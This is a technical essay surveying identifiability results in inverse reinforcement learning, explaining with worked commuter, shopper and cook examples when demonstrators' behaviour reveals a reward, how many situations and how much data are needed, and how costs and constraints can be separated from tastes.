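Budgets resemble missing actions. Once the state includes the money left, a rich and a poor shopper with the same tastes count as one demonstrator in the theorem. The poor shopper's record adds data on states that the rich shopper seldom reaches, but it doesn't reduce the shaping ambiguity unless the analyst also restricts the reward.

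### Different degrees of patience

Two people in exactly the same situation can also determine the reward if one is more patient than the other. Take two discount factors $\gamma_1\ne\gamma_2$ and common dynamics $P_a$, and suppose that some change $(w^1,w^2)$ to the two lists of values leaves both people's behaviour unchanged. It must satisfy

$$w^1-w^2=P_a(\gamma_1w^1-\gamma_2w^2)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

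The left-hand side is the same for all actions, so $(P_a-P_b)(\gamma_1w^1-\gamma_2w^2)=0$ for any two actions $a$ and $b$. If constant vectors are the only ones that all these differences send to zero, then $\gamma_1w^1-\gamma_2w^2$ is constant. By the first equation, $w^1-w^2$ is also constant, so $w^1$ and $w^2$ are too. Rolland and colleagues state this condition as the stacked differences $P_{a_1}-P_{a_j}$ having rank $n-1$, and show that it is also necessary.

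In the open corridor, "stay" and "right" differ at places 1 and 2, so the rank is 2 and the condition holds. A patient and an impatient walker feel the same about the effort of a step but give different weight to where it leads, so comparing them separates the effort from the destination, as the blocked steps did. Differences in patience are harder to use with real people, because transport records may show which buses failed to turn up but don't contain anyone's discount factor.

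Rolland and colleagues point out that the same rank condition determines whether one demonstrator is enough when the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that this restriction is partly testable, because many policies don't fit any reward of that kind. But a policy that fits one doesn't prove that the person is indifferent to what she does, as the case of the town-favouring woman shows.

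### What no number of demonstrators reveals

Some states change regardless of what anyone does. A commuter can take the car or the bus, but she can't change the weather. If we add 5 to the reward for everything she does on rainy days, her behavior stays the same, because all her actions on a rainy day improve by the same amount and none of them affects the chance of rain tomorrow. The same is true of every other commuter, including those in cities with a different climate.

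Rolland and colleagues prove this for any number of demonstrators and any state variable whose next value depends only on its present one. If the variable has $m$ possible values, the analyst can add a separate constant to the reward for each, so with two demonstrators the rank is at most $2n-m$. Such variables are common in economics. A firm's productivity may drift regardless of its investments, and a shop can't control demand. Permanent traits are an extreme case. If the reward may depend on where a person grew up, for example, the analyst can't tell from any record of choices whether people from one region are better off than people from another.

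Whether this matters depends on how the analyst will use the reward. He can predict how people travel in the rain without knowing how much they dislike rain, but he needs to know this to predict who would move to a drier city, because the weather people experience then depends on whether they move.

### Known features

An analyst can do better by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot f(s,a)$, with only the weights unknown. A shaping change is then possible only if some combination of the features can produce it. Rolland and colleagues add the features to the stacked matrix as $d$ more columns, along with equations that tie them to the first person's values, and require a rank of $2n+d-1$ to recover the reward up to an added constant. If no combination of the features is constant, the rank can reach $2n+d$, in which case the analyst recovers the weights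 exactly. In their model of a firm with drifting productivity, three features are enough for exact recovery, although the unrestricted reward cannot be recovered.

In the corridor, suppose the analyst knows that only two things matter, being at place 3 and trying to take a step from place 1 or 2. Ada's record alone is then enough to recover the reward. The earlier reward, in which she likes the second step, is ruled out because it makes that step worth $+1$ and the first worth $-1$, whereas both steps must now have the same weight. This result depends on the two steps being equally tiring. If the second step is actually pleasant, the analyst will attribute some of the pleasure to place 3.

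A budget can supply a restriction that is easier to defend. Suppose that the only state is the money left, that buying nothing is free, and that shoppers care about what they buy and not about the money in their pocket as such. Any shaping change $\Phi(m)$ must then leave the reward for buying nothing independent of $m$, which means that $(1-\gamma)\Phi(m)$ is the same for every $m$. So $\Phi$ is constant, and one shopper's record determines the reward up to a constant. If the state also includes where she is, the same argument only shows that $\Phi$ doesn't depend on money, and the value of each place remains free. (This too is a derivation from the shaping formula and not a published theorem.)

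Analysts have tried other restrictions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards. Rawat and Rust mention that, according to van der Laan and colleagues (2026), the reward is fully determined if the analyst knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Setting one action's reward to zero in every state is a special case of this condition, and the same objection applies to the general condition.

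### Predicting what people would do in a new situation

Often the analyst only wants to predict behaviour in a new situation, and can leave the remaining ambiguity unresolved if every reward that fits the observed people gives the same behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition. They add the new situation to the stacked matrix as a third person, which adds $n$ columns for her values, along with the equations that link her to the first person. If the rank rises by exactly $n$, the first two people's records are enough to predict her behaviour. If it rises by more, at least one reward fits the first two people but predicts the wrong behaviour for the third.

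Suppose only Bea's first step is blocked, so the rank for Ada and Bea together is 4. Adding a person whose first step works half the time raises the rank by 3, to 7, so the analyst can predict that person's behavior without knowing why people walk to the end. Adding a person whose second step is blocked instead raises the rank by 4, to 8, so he can't predict her behavior. The true reward implies that she tries the second step 27 percent of the time, while the reward on which people enjoy that step implies 73 percent.

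Predicting the effects of a change in access requires even less. If someone has every action available and the dynamics are otherwise equal, any reward that fits her behaviour correctly predicts what people with the same tastes will do when they lack some of the actions. A town can therefore ignore potential shaping when it predicts how commuters would travel after a railway line closed, or after one opened if it has records from people who already have a train. The ambiguity matters only when a change affects how well actions work or where they lead.

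Rolland and colleagues ask when observing two people with different levels of patience is enough to predict how a third, with any other level of patience, would act in the same environment. One sufficient condition is that the transition matrix of one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking this action before or after any other doesn't change where a person is likely to end up. An action that never changes the state meets this condition. When no action meets it, the prediction can fail, as they show in an example with three states and two actions.

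Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report from their earlier work that a reward must be correct up to a constant to carry over exactly to all small changes in the dynamics. An analyst who wants correct predictions for every possible change therefore has to recover the reward that precisely.

### The directions that feasible options reveal

With features there is a simple picture of what each person's options can show. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who knows the right reward weights and wants a machine to learn them from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Without noise, each piece of feedback comes down to a statement that one course of action is at least as good as another:

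$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0$$

Here $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$ are two feasible trajectories, and $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of discounted feature totals along a trajectory ($\Phi$ no longer denotes a shaping function). Feedback from one environment constrains only the product of $w$ with differences of the form $\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)$. If these differences have no component in some direction, no amount of feedback from that environment can determine the weights in that direction. Larian and colleagues prove that when a second environment adds a new direction, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but are ruled out by the second.

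Suppose a commuter's options are described by speed and comfort, with the train at $(2,1)$, the bus at $(1,0)$ and walking at $(0,0)$. Without the train, her options differ only by $(1,0)$, so her choices show how much she cares about speed but not how much she cares about comfort. With the train, the differences are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so her choices can reveal both weights. Missing options therefore matter for learning weights, even though they never help with potential shaping. Two people who each lack an option can together reveal weights that neither reveals alone.

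Covering every direction is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose one person chooses between two trips that differ only in speed, and another between two that differ only in comfort. If both always choose the better trip, the analyst learns that people like speed and comfort but not how much of one they would give up for the other, because nobody faced that choice. If choices are soft-optimal, the analyst can infer the size of each weight from the odds and work out the trade-off, but only by assuming that the two people are equally noisy. Larian and colleagues give an example with two grid layouts in which one provides all the evidence the other would, and more. The teacher's choice of environment therefore matters, and their method chooses the environments first and the feedback second.

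They also prove that unlimited comparisons between any two trajectories narrow down the reward further than unlimited demonstrations, which only compare trajectories with the same starting point. One reason is that potential shaping changes a path's total discounted reward by $\Phi$ at the start of the path, and this change cancels when both paths start in the same place. The woman's trips can't show whether she likes town, but she could say whether she would rather begin the week there.

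### Known dynamics, known noise and identical rewards

An analyst who estimates the dynamics from data can't simply compute the rank. Two women with identical buses will seem to have slightly different ones after a hundred trips each, and the estimated matrix will then reach the required rank of $2n-1$ although the true one does not. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test. Let $\sigma$ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far it is from losing another independent equation, and let $\epsilon$ be a bound on the error in each transition matrix. The true matrix satisfies the rank condition if

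$$\sigma>\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

For the reliable bus and the bus that fails half the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.146. If only the reliability of the bus to town is uncertain, the analyst passes the test as long as his estimate for each woman is within about 10 percentage points of the truth. The test is conservative, since the two buses would still differ even if both estimates were off by 20 points.

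Beliefs are a harder problem, because people choose according to what they think will happen. Suppose the second woman likes town and doesn't know that her bus is unreliable. She sets out half the time, like the first. The analyst, who knows the true reliability, sees that a worse bus made no difference to her and concludes that neither woman cares about town. The leftover equation holds exactly, so he can't detect his error from it. He could avoid it only by using the dynamics she believes in, which he would have to learn from something other than her trips.

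An unknown $\lambda$ does little harm if it is the same for everyone. Multiplying $\lambda$, the rewards and the values by the same number changes no choice, so the analyst fails to recover only the unit of measurement. Noise that differs between people does more harm. Return to the Bea with two blocked steps and suppose that her $\lambda$ is 2 while the analyst assumes 1. Her log odds of trying are then $-0.5$, and he concludes that an attempt lowers her reward by half the true amount. He also finds place 3 better than place 2 by 1.5 instead of 2, and place 2 worse than place 1 by 0.5, although they are equally good. The one leftover equation does not reveal these errors, because it compares the women's odds at place 3, where both actions are equally good and noise makes no difference. If one of those actions had been better, the women's odds there would have differed and revealed the problem.

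Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition stays the same if a different strongly convex penalty replaces entropy in the logit model of noisy choice, though the recovered reward changes. They leave open whether any such penalty describes real people well. The result fails for people who always take the best action, or who take it except for an occasional random one, because their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that their own guarantees still hold, with an extra error term, when demonstrators are only approximately soft-optimal.

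The most important assumption is that people have identical rewards. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, when the condition holds, either a single reward fits both people or none does, but the leftover equations reveal only some differences in taste. If Bea dislikes trying twice as much as Ada does, her log odds are $-2$, and the analyst attributes the extra dislike to the places. He concludes that place 2 is worth 3.1 more to Ada than place 1, when the true difference is 1.1, and the check at place 3 still passes. He would make the same mistake if the women had the same tastes but found it unpleasant to be turned back. The theorem requires an attempt to be worth the same whether or not it succeeds, so anything people feel about failing has to be represented through the state they end up in.

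Observing one person in two situations makes the assumption easier to believe. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single demonstrator whose environment changes while her reward stays the same, provided that she adapts to each change. For example, one could observe a commuter before and after her bus service gets worse.

A deadline can have the same effect without any change in the environment. Cao and colleagues prove that repeatedly observing one person who has a fixed number of decisions can determine her reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows what the final state is worth to her. In the open corridor, three decisions starting from place 1 are enough. Only the known final reward follows the last decision, so Ada's choice there reveals what an attempt is worth to her, just as Bea's blocked steps did. Her earlier choices then show how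 much she values each place.

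## How different the situations must be, and what unequal skill changes

The rank condition assumes that the analyst knows both people's policies exactly. With a finite record he knows them only approximately, and two situations can satisfy the condition yet be so similar that he would need an enormous record to benefit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a two-state, two-action example, which is easiest to follow as travel between home and town.

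Clara and Dora both value a day in town at 1 and a day at home at 0, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. Every day they choose "stay" or "go", but their transport is so erratic that the choice hardly matters. Clara is at home the next day 75 percent of the time, whatever she chooses. Dora is at home the next day 25 percent of the time, except that choosing "stay" while at home raises the chance by a small amount $\beta$.

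The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero, but when $\beta$ is small, the true reward is hard to distinguish from the opposite one, on which a day in town is worth $-1$. Clara's choices have no consequences, so she picks each action half the time under either reward. With $\beta=0.01$, Dora chooses "stay" at home 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and would choose it 50.2 percent of the time under the opposite one. These two figures are two standard errors apart only after about 50,000 of her decisions at home. Judged by the opposite reward, her actual behaviour falls only about 0.0001 short of the best possible.

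Now suppose the analyst settles on the opposite reward and uses it to plan for Emma, who has the same tastes. Emma can leave home whenever she likes, and once in town she remains there. Under the true reward she would leave home with a probability of 79 percent each day, but the analyst's plan has her leave with a probability of 4 percent. Averaged over starting at home and starting in town, the plan loses 4.81 of the 16.2 she could have had, counting the entropy bonus. (The transition rule printed in the paper would give a loss of about 1.1. The rule described here reproduces the published 4.81.)

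### Angles between situations

The rank condition checks only whether two people's subspaces of undetectable reward changes share anything besides the constants, and ignores how close together the rest of the subspaces lie. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles. The first principal angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace, $U_1$, and any direction in the other, $U_2$. Each later angle is the smallest one left among directions at right angles to those already used:

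$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{u\in U_1,\;w\in U_2} u\cdot w\quad\text{with } \|u\|=\|w\|=1,\;\; u\perp u_j,\; w\perp w_j\;\text{ for all } j<i$$

Here $u_j$ and $w_j$ are the directions that gave angle $j$. Both subspaces contain the constants, so $\theta_1$ is always zero, and $\theta_2$ is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. For Clara and Dora, $\theta_2$ is about 0.36 degrees when $\beta=0.01$ and about 36 degrees when $\beta=0.75$, its largest possible value. For Clara and Emma, $\theta_2$ is 49 degrees.

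The angle depends on the effects of people's actions, and situations that look very different can have an angle of zero. If $\beta$ were zero, Clara would still spend three quarters of her days at home and Dora one quarter, but neither could affect where she ends up, so the two subspaces would coincide.

Suppose that, by the standard of the learned reward, each of two experts falls at most $\hat\varepsilon$ short of the best possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in any environment whatever, the plan that is best for the learned reward then falls at most $\varepsilon$ short by the standard of the true one, where

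$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus, the size of the rewards and the discount factor. In the proof, each expert's near-optimal behaviour confines the error in the learned reward to a narrow strip around her subspace. The two strips overlap only in a small region if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are almost parallel, they overlap over a long distance and the overlap contains the opposite reward.

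For Clara and Dora, the factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 100,000 at $\beta=0.01$ and about 11 at $\beta=0.75$. With the authors' explicit values for entropy, the other constants multiply $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than $10^{15}$ in this example, not counting the angle factor, and they grow exponentially as people become less random or more patient. These are worst-case bounds, and the authors leave open when they can be improved. I would therefore use the theorem to compare pairs of situations, not to calculate how much data a study needs.

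At small angles, halving $\theta_2$ quadruples the bound. The paper's algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so offsetting this would take sixteen times as much data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, gives a better rate for rewards that are weighted sums of features. With $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, and the paper shows that no method can improve much on this when the dynamics are deterministic. At that rate, half the angle takes four times as much data, which agrees with the example, where Dora would need about 200,000 decisions if $\beta$ were 0.005.

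Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have another theorem for an analyst who has observed only one expert. If her environment is $P^0$ and the new one is $P$, the loss is at most

$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big\},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the two environments and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards the analyst considers possible. More data reduce only the first term. The second is small when the transition probabilities have barely changed, so a reward learned from one commuter may be good enough to predict the effect of a slightly worse bus, even with the shaping ambiguity unresolved. The requirement that a reward be correct up to a constant applies to exact predictions, and this theorem allows some error.

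### Choosing which situations to observe

An analyst who can choose where to observe people should therefore look for large angles. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure with a guarantee. The learner has a fixed list of possible dynamics and chooses, in each round, which one an expert should demonstrate under next. This would suit a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

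For each environment, the learner calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward weights in each direction. This response measures how much information a demonstration there provides. The learner adds up the information collected so far, then picks the environment that provides the most information in the directions where the total is still small. In the travel example, if the only unknown is the value of a day in town, one of Emma's decisions at home provides about 10,000 times as much information as one of Dora's decisions with $\beta=0.01$.

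The calculation has a circular element, because the response depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. Villin and colleagues deal with this by a warm-up, in which the learner goes through the whole list in turn until its estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, they prove that the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of order

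$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{nm},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward directions that the listed environments can reveal between them, and $d_*$ is $d_U$ multiplied by a factor for how noisy the demonstrations are relative to the information they carry. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner who keeps going through the list in turn, the same analysis gives a bound that has the length of the list in place of $d_U$, which is worse when most environments on a long list duplicate each other.

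For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For instance, if the list contained only Clara's situation, the learner would know nothing about what Emma would do, however long it watched Clara.

The guarantee requires a reward that is linear in known features, soft-optimal experts with a known $\lambda$, and a warm-up that lasts at most half the rounds. The learner has to guess how long the warm-up must be, because the required length depends on the unknown reward. Villin and colleagues think their bound on this length is too cautious. If the assumed $\lambda$ is wrong, the loss grows in proportion to how suboptimal the experts are under the assumed value.

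A researcher studying commuters can't change the bus network for each interview, but she can choose which towns to survey. The same calculation would rank those towns, provided people in different towns share tastes.

### Carrying a reward into one new environment

Often the analyst cannot choose the situations and must use expert demonstrations from one environment (the source) to plan for another (the target). The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the source, then plan in the target as if the estimate were exact. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this wastes data. The fitted source values never satisfy their equations perfectly, and this two-stage procedure treats the residual error as reward in the target problem.

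Their alternative solves the source and target equations together as one minimax problem, in which the outer step looks for values that fit and the inner step looks for the largest violation of the equations. To first order, the leftover error from the source then cancels out of the target equation. Errors from estimating the dynamics of both environments remain. ("Minimax" describes the estimator here. The paper does not prove a lower bound on what any method could achieve.)

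Hao and colleagues bound the squared error in the target values by terms of order $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observed transitions in the source and the target. The bound on the resulting plan's loss scales as the square root of that bound, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. It shrinks much more slowly than the bound of Villin and colleagues, though both are upper bounds and the methods may do better in practice. The source data must also cover what people would do under the best plan in the target.

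None of this resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping. Hao and colleagues pick one reward by fixing the average reward of a chosen policy in each state, and they take that choice as given. If the analyst observes only Clara and sets the reward for "stay" to zero everywhere, he infers the flat reward and predicts that Emma will leave home 50 percent of the time instead of 79 percent. Solving Clara's and Emma's equations together doesn't help, because the error comes from the assumption about "stay", not from noise.

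### States that some people never visit

All these results require data on the states that matter, but people with few options visit few states. For example, a commuter with no train service has no reason to be on a station platform. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fill such gaps with data on other people's behaviour, while allowing each person to have a different reward.

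They assume instead that people's choices follow a few shared patterns. These choices can be written as a table of log odds relative to some reference action, with a row for each person and a column for each action in each state. If the table has rank $k$, each row is a weighted sum of the same $k$ patterns. For example, suppose $k=1$ and one commuter's log odds of taking the train instead of the bus are 2 at the central station and 1 at a suburban one. If another commuter's log odds are 1 at the central station, they must be 0.5 at the suburban one, even though she has never been there.

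With two patterns, say one for speed and one for comfort, this works only if the people who do use the suburban station differ in both respects. If they all have the same mixture of the two, their choices show only that combination. Tran and colleagues require that any error in the table that the low-rank assumption allows would show up in at least one person-state pair in the data. Their constant $c_0$ measures how well a data set meets this requirement. With $n$ observed choices, their bound on the error in the log odds is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}/c_0$, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how unevenly the data are spread. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives each person's reward from the log odds and a normalisation that everyone's reward must satisfy.

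The low-rank assumption is about choices, not rewards, so the analyst can test it on the choice data. Rewards built from a few features don't guarantee that it holds, because the best policy is not a linear function of the reward. The theorem also covers only the exact calculation of the rewards, while the paper's software uses a faster approximation.

The method requires everyone to be in the same environment, which is a more serious limitation when people have unequal options. The two cooks with identical tastes had log odds of 1.2 and $-0.6$ for trying a soufflé. A table of rank one fits both perfectly, with weights of 1 and $-0.5$ on a single pattern, and the analyst would conclude that one cook likes soufflés and the other dislikes them. The analyst should therefore make a separate table for each situation and pool people only within it.

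### Skill as an error rate

In the example of the cooks, skill changed the outcome of an attempt. In another common model, which has different consequences, everyone has the same actions and dynamics but $\lambda$ differs, so a less skilled person more often picks an action that is worse by her own standards.

In a one-off choice, the log odds of choosing one option over another are the difference in their utilities divided by $\lambda$. Someone with log odds of 0.5 for the train over the bus may therefore value the train 0.5 more and have $\lambda=1$, or value it 5 more and have $\lambda=10$. Observing more choices from the same menu cannot distinguish a weak preference from a strong one combined with frequent mistakes. For one person, the choice of $\lambda$ only sets the units of utility, so Hao and colleagues set the source expert's $\lambda$ to 1. Setting everyone's $\lambda$ to 1 also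 assumes that they all make mistakes at the same rate.

If two people share tastes, the ratio of their log odds gives the ratio of their error rates, unless they are indifferent. With three options, the analyst can also test the assumption of shared tastes, because a higher error rate $\lambda$ must shrink all log odds by the same factor. A higher $\lambda$ cannot reverse their sign, so unequal error rates alone can't explain why one cook usually tries the soufflé and the other usually makes the omelette.

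In sequential problems, the theorems for two demonstrators assume that $\lambda$ is known. The papers do not state the condition for an unknown error rate, but it can be derived here from the same equations. Measure rewards in units of person 1's $\lambda$, so that $\lambda_1=1$, and leave $\lambda_2$ unknown. Equating the two expressions for the shared reward gives, for every action $a$,

$$(I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v^1-(I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v^2-\lambda_2\log\pi^2(a\mid\cdot)=-\log\pi^1(a\mid\cdot).$$

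These equations are still linear. The unknown error rate adds one entry to the list of unknowns and one column to the stacked matrix, containing the logs of person 2's choice probabilities. If $M$ is the matrix from the original rank condition and $\ell$ is this column, the two policies determine both the reward (up to a constant) and $\lambda_2$ if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\,(M\;\;\ell)=2n.$$

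So the original condition must hold, with rank $2n-1$, and $\ell$ must not be a linear combination of the other columns. The second requirement fails when the true reward is the sum of a change that person 1's behaviour can't reveal and a change that person 2's behaviour can't reveal.

The two women with different buses are such a case. The one with the reliable bus sets out half the time, as she would at any $\lambda$, so her behaviour doesn't provide a unit of measurement. The equations then give $D_1=2\lambda_2$. The analyst learns that she prefers town and dislikes the journey, and the relative strength of the two feelings, but not how strong either one is.

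The corridor with both of Bea's steps blocked has the same problem, because both actions at place 3 are worth 2. Suppose instead that trying to go right lowers the reward by 1 there as well, and that Bea's $\lambda$ is 2. Both women face the same consequences at place 3, but Ada's log odds of trying are $-1$ and Bea's are $-0.5$, so the analyst can see that Bea's $\lambda$ is twice Ada's. He doubles Bea's log odds at the other two places and recovers the true reward. In practice, it helps to find at least one choice in which both people have the same options with the same consequences and neither is indifferent.

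The extra unknown also uses up one of the checks on shared tastes, leaving $nk-2n$. With two actions, no checks remain, so Bea's record fits equally well if her $\lambda$ is 1 and she minds trying half as much as Ada does. Skill that varies by state is harder still, because it can add as many as $n$ columns instead of one, and two actions per state then give too few equations.

### Demonstrators with a known shortfall

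Both models of skill depend on a formula for how people err. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without one. They require a number $\varepsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$, an upper limit on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward. Write $d_k$ for the discounted share of time she spends on each action in each state. The analyst keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

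$$\max_d\, r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator }k,$$

where $d$ ranges over everything that is possible in the environment. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, since otherwise a limit on the shortfall would have no fixed meaning.

Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it, provided her limit is correct. Suppose one commuter always takes the bus and another always walks. A reward of one half for each of these and zero for the train makes both commuters optimal, so it stays in the set whatever limits the analyst declares. No number of such commuters can show that the train is best. If a third commuter always takes the train, she falls one half short of optimal under this reward, so any limit below one half for her rules it out. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, the set becomes strictly smaller if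 the new person's limit is below the share of her time spent on things no earlier demonstrator did, divided by the number of state-action pairs already observed.

They also bound how far the optimal policy can fall short under any remaining reward. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. The other requires, for each seriously wrong reward, a demonstrator whose shortfall is close to her limit under some correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. No one has to be nearly optimal, and people who are each competent at a different part of a task can meet this condition together.

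Kim and colleagues then compare their method with maximum-entropy estimation that gives each person a separate noise level, and with methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators. They construct data sets for which their own bound is arbitrarily small while either alternative remains wrong by a fixed amount. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the demonstrators in these data sets need not follow the logit formula. If people are soft-optimal and the analyst knows their situations and error rates, maximum likelihood uses the size of their log odds, which the limits do not use.

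The theorems also recover a set of rewards rather than a single one. That set always includes the flat reward, so the analyst needs a further rule for choosing, such as taking the reward that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be poor. The analyst also needs values for the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown, but a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. For a commuter without a train, the limit has to cover everything she loses by not having one, and the analyst can't calculate that without already knowing how much she values the train.

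## Theorems on separating an unknown constraint from the reward

So far, the analyst has known what each person can do. If he has to learn this from behaviour too, he can explain why someone didn't take a train by either a dislike of trains or a lack of money for the fare. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) assume that they know the reward, because it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Differences between people can remove part of this ambiguity if people share either their tastes or their constraint.

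### A limit on average spending

Gaurav and colleagues distinguish a hard constraint, such as never using more than 3 units of energy, from a soft one, such as using no more than 3 units on average. The shopper with 20 dollars had a hard budget, and the money she had left was part of the state. A limit on average spending is easier to analyse because it acts like a fixed penalty on each dollar spent.

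Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of an action and $b_i$ the most that person $i$ may spend, in expected discounted total. She is soft-optimal, so she solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\sum_t\gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le b_i,$$

where $H$ is entropy. Now replace the limit with a charge of $\kappa_i\ge0$ for every unit of cost. This subtracts $\kappa_i\big(\mathbb E_\pi\sum_t\gamma^tc(s_t,a_t)-b_i\big)$ from her objective. The part with $b_i$ doesn't depend on what she does, so she faces an ordinary problem without a limit, in which her reward is

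$$u_i(s,a)=r(s,a)-\kappa_i\,c(s,a).$$

At the lowest price that keeps her within her limit, she behaves exactly as she does under the limit. This price is zero if the limit doesn't affect her, and it rises as the limit tightens. (Many papers write $\lambda$ for this price, but here $\lambda$ is the noise in people's choices.) I will call $u_i$ her apparent reward, since an analyst who ignored the limit would infer it.

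*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this equivalence for soft-optimal people whose limit leaves them some room. The equivalence fails for perfect maximisers. Suppose driving is better than cycling by 1 and someone may drive at most three days in four. The right penalty on driving is then 1, which makes her indifferent between the two. The apparent reward therefore fits her behaviour, but it would fit driving every day equally well.

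In the commuting example, suppose everyone can use all three ways of travelling and values them at 2, 1 and 0 as before. The train now costs 3 dollars, the bus costs 1 dollar and walking is free.

| Average spending limit per trip | Price $\kappa$ | Train | Bus | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1.53 dollars (Fay) | 0.5 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| 0.89 dollars (Gita) | 1 | 15.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

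If the analyst observes only Gita and knows nothing about her constraint, he learns nothing about her tastes. He can pick any reward $r$, define the cost as $c=r-u$, and set the limit at the cost she incurs. With a price of 1, her apparent reward is $r-c=u$, so $r$ fits her behaviour perfectly.

### Two people with different limits

Adding a second person with the same tastes but a different limit narrows the set of possible rewards from all rewards to a line. This result is derived here and is not a published theorem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention learning from several people with different constraints only as future work.

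For two people with the same dynamics and discount factor, the one-demonstrator formula gives

$$\lambda\log\pi^i(a\mid\cdot)=r(\cdot,a)-\kappa_i\,c(\cdot,a)-(I-\gamma P_a)\,v^i,\qquad i=1,2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi^1(a\mid\cdot)}{\pi^2(a\mid\cdot)}=(\kappa_2-\kappa_1)\,c(\cdot,a)-(I-\gamma P_a)(v^1-v^2).$$

The analyst observes the left-hand side, so he learns the cost up to its scale and potential shaping. The scale doesn't matter because, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, multiplying the cost and the limit by the same positive number gives an equivalent constraint. Shaping doesn't matter much either, because from a given starting point it adds the same amount to every policy's expected total cost, which only shifts the limit.

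Fay's log odds of choosing the train and the bus over walking are both 0.5, while Gita's are $-1$ and 0, respectively. The differences between the two people are 1.5 for the train and 0.5 for the bus, so an analyst can infer, without seeing any fares, that the train uses three times as much of the limited resource as the bus.

He still can't find the reward. If he adds $t\,c$ to it and $t$ to both women's prices, neither woman's apparent reward changes. These rewards all fit:

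| Value of $t$ | Train | Bus | Fay's price | Gita's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (true) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Prices can't be negative, so the rewards that fit form a half-line starting at Fay's apparent reward. If he doesn't know which woman has the tighter limit, the rewards on a second half-line also fit. This one starts at Gita's apparent reward and runs in the opposite direction. Rewards on it imply that the women are short of something that walking uses up, such as energy.

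Observing more people with constraints doesn't help, even if their dynamics differ, because the same change works for all of them. A third person does provide a check if she shares the others' tastes, dynamics and type of constraint, because her apparent reward must then lie on the same line, up to shaping.

To find the reward, the analyst needs an anchor, someone he knows to be unconstrained. Suppose Iris has no limit. Her log odds, 2 and 1, are then the true differences in reward, and he can use them to compute Fay's and Gita's prices. (In a sequential problem, Iris's choices determine the reward only up to potential shaping.) If he has a record of people's limits, he can recognise an anchor because she spends less than her limit. The biggest spender isn't necessarily an anchor, since she may be at her limit too.

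The anchor must have the same tastes as the others. If Iris particularly likes walking, her apparent reward will usually lie off the line and the analyst will notice. But if she values the train at 3.5 and the bus at 1.5 because she enjoys anything expensive, her apparent reward will lie on the line, and he will overestimate how much Fay and Gita want the train.

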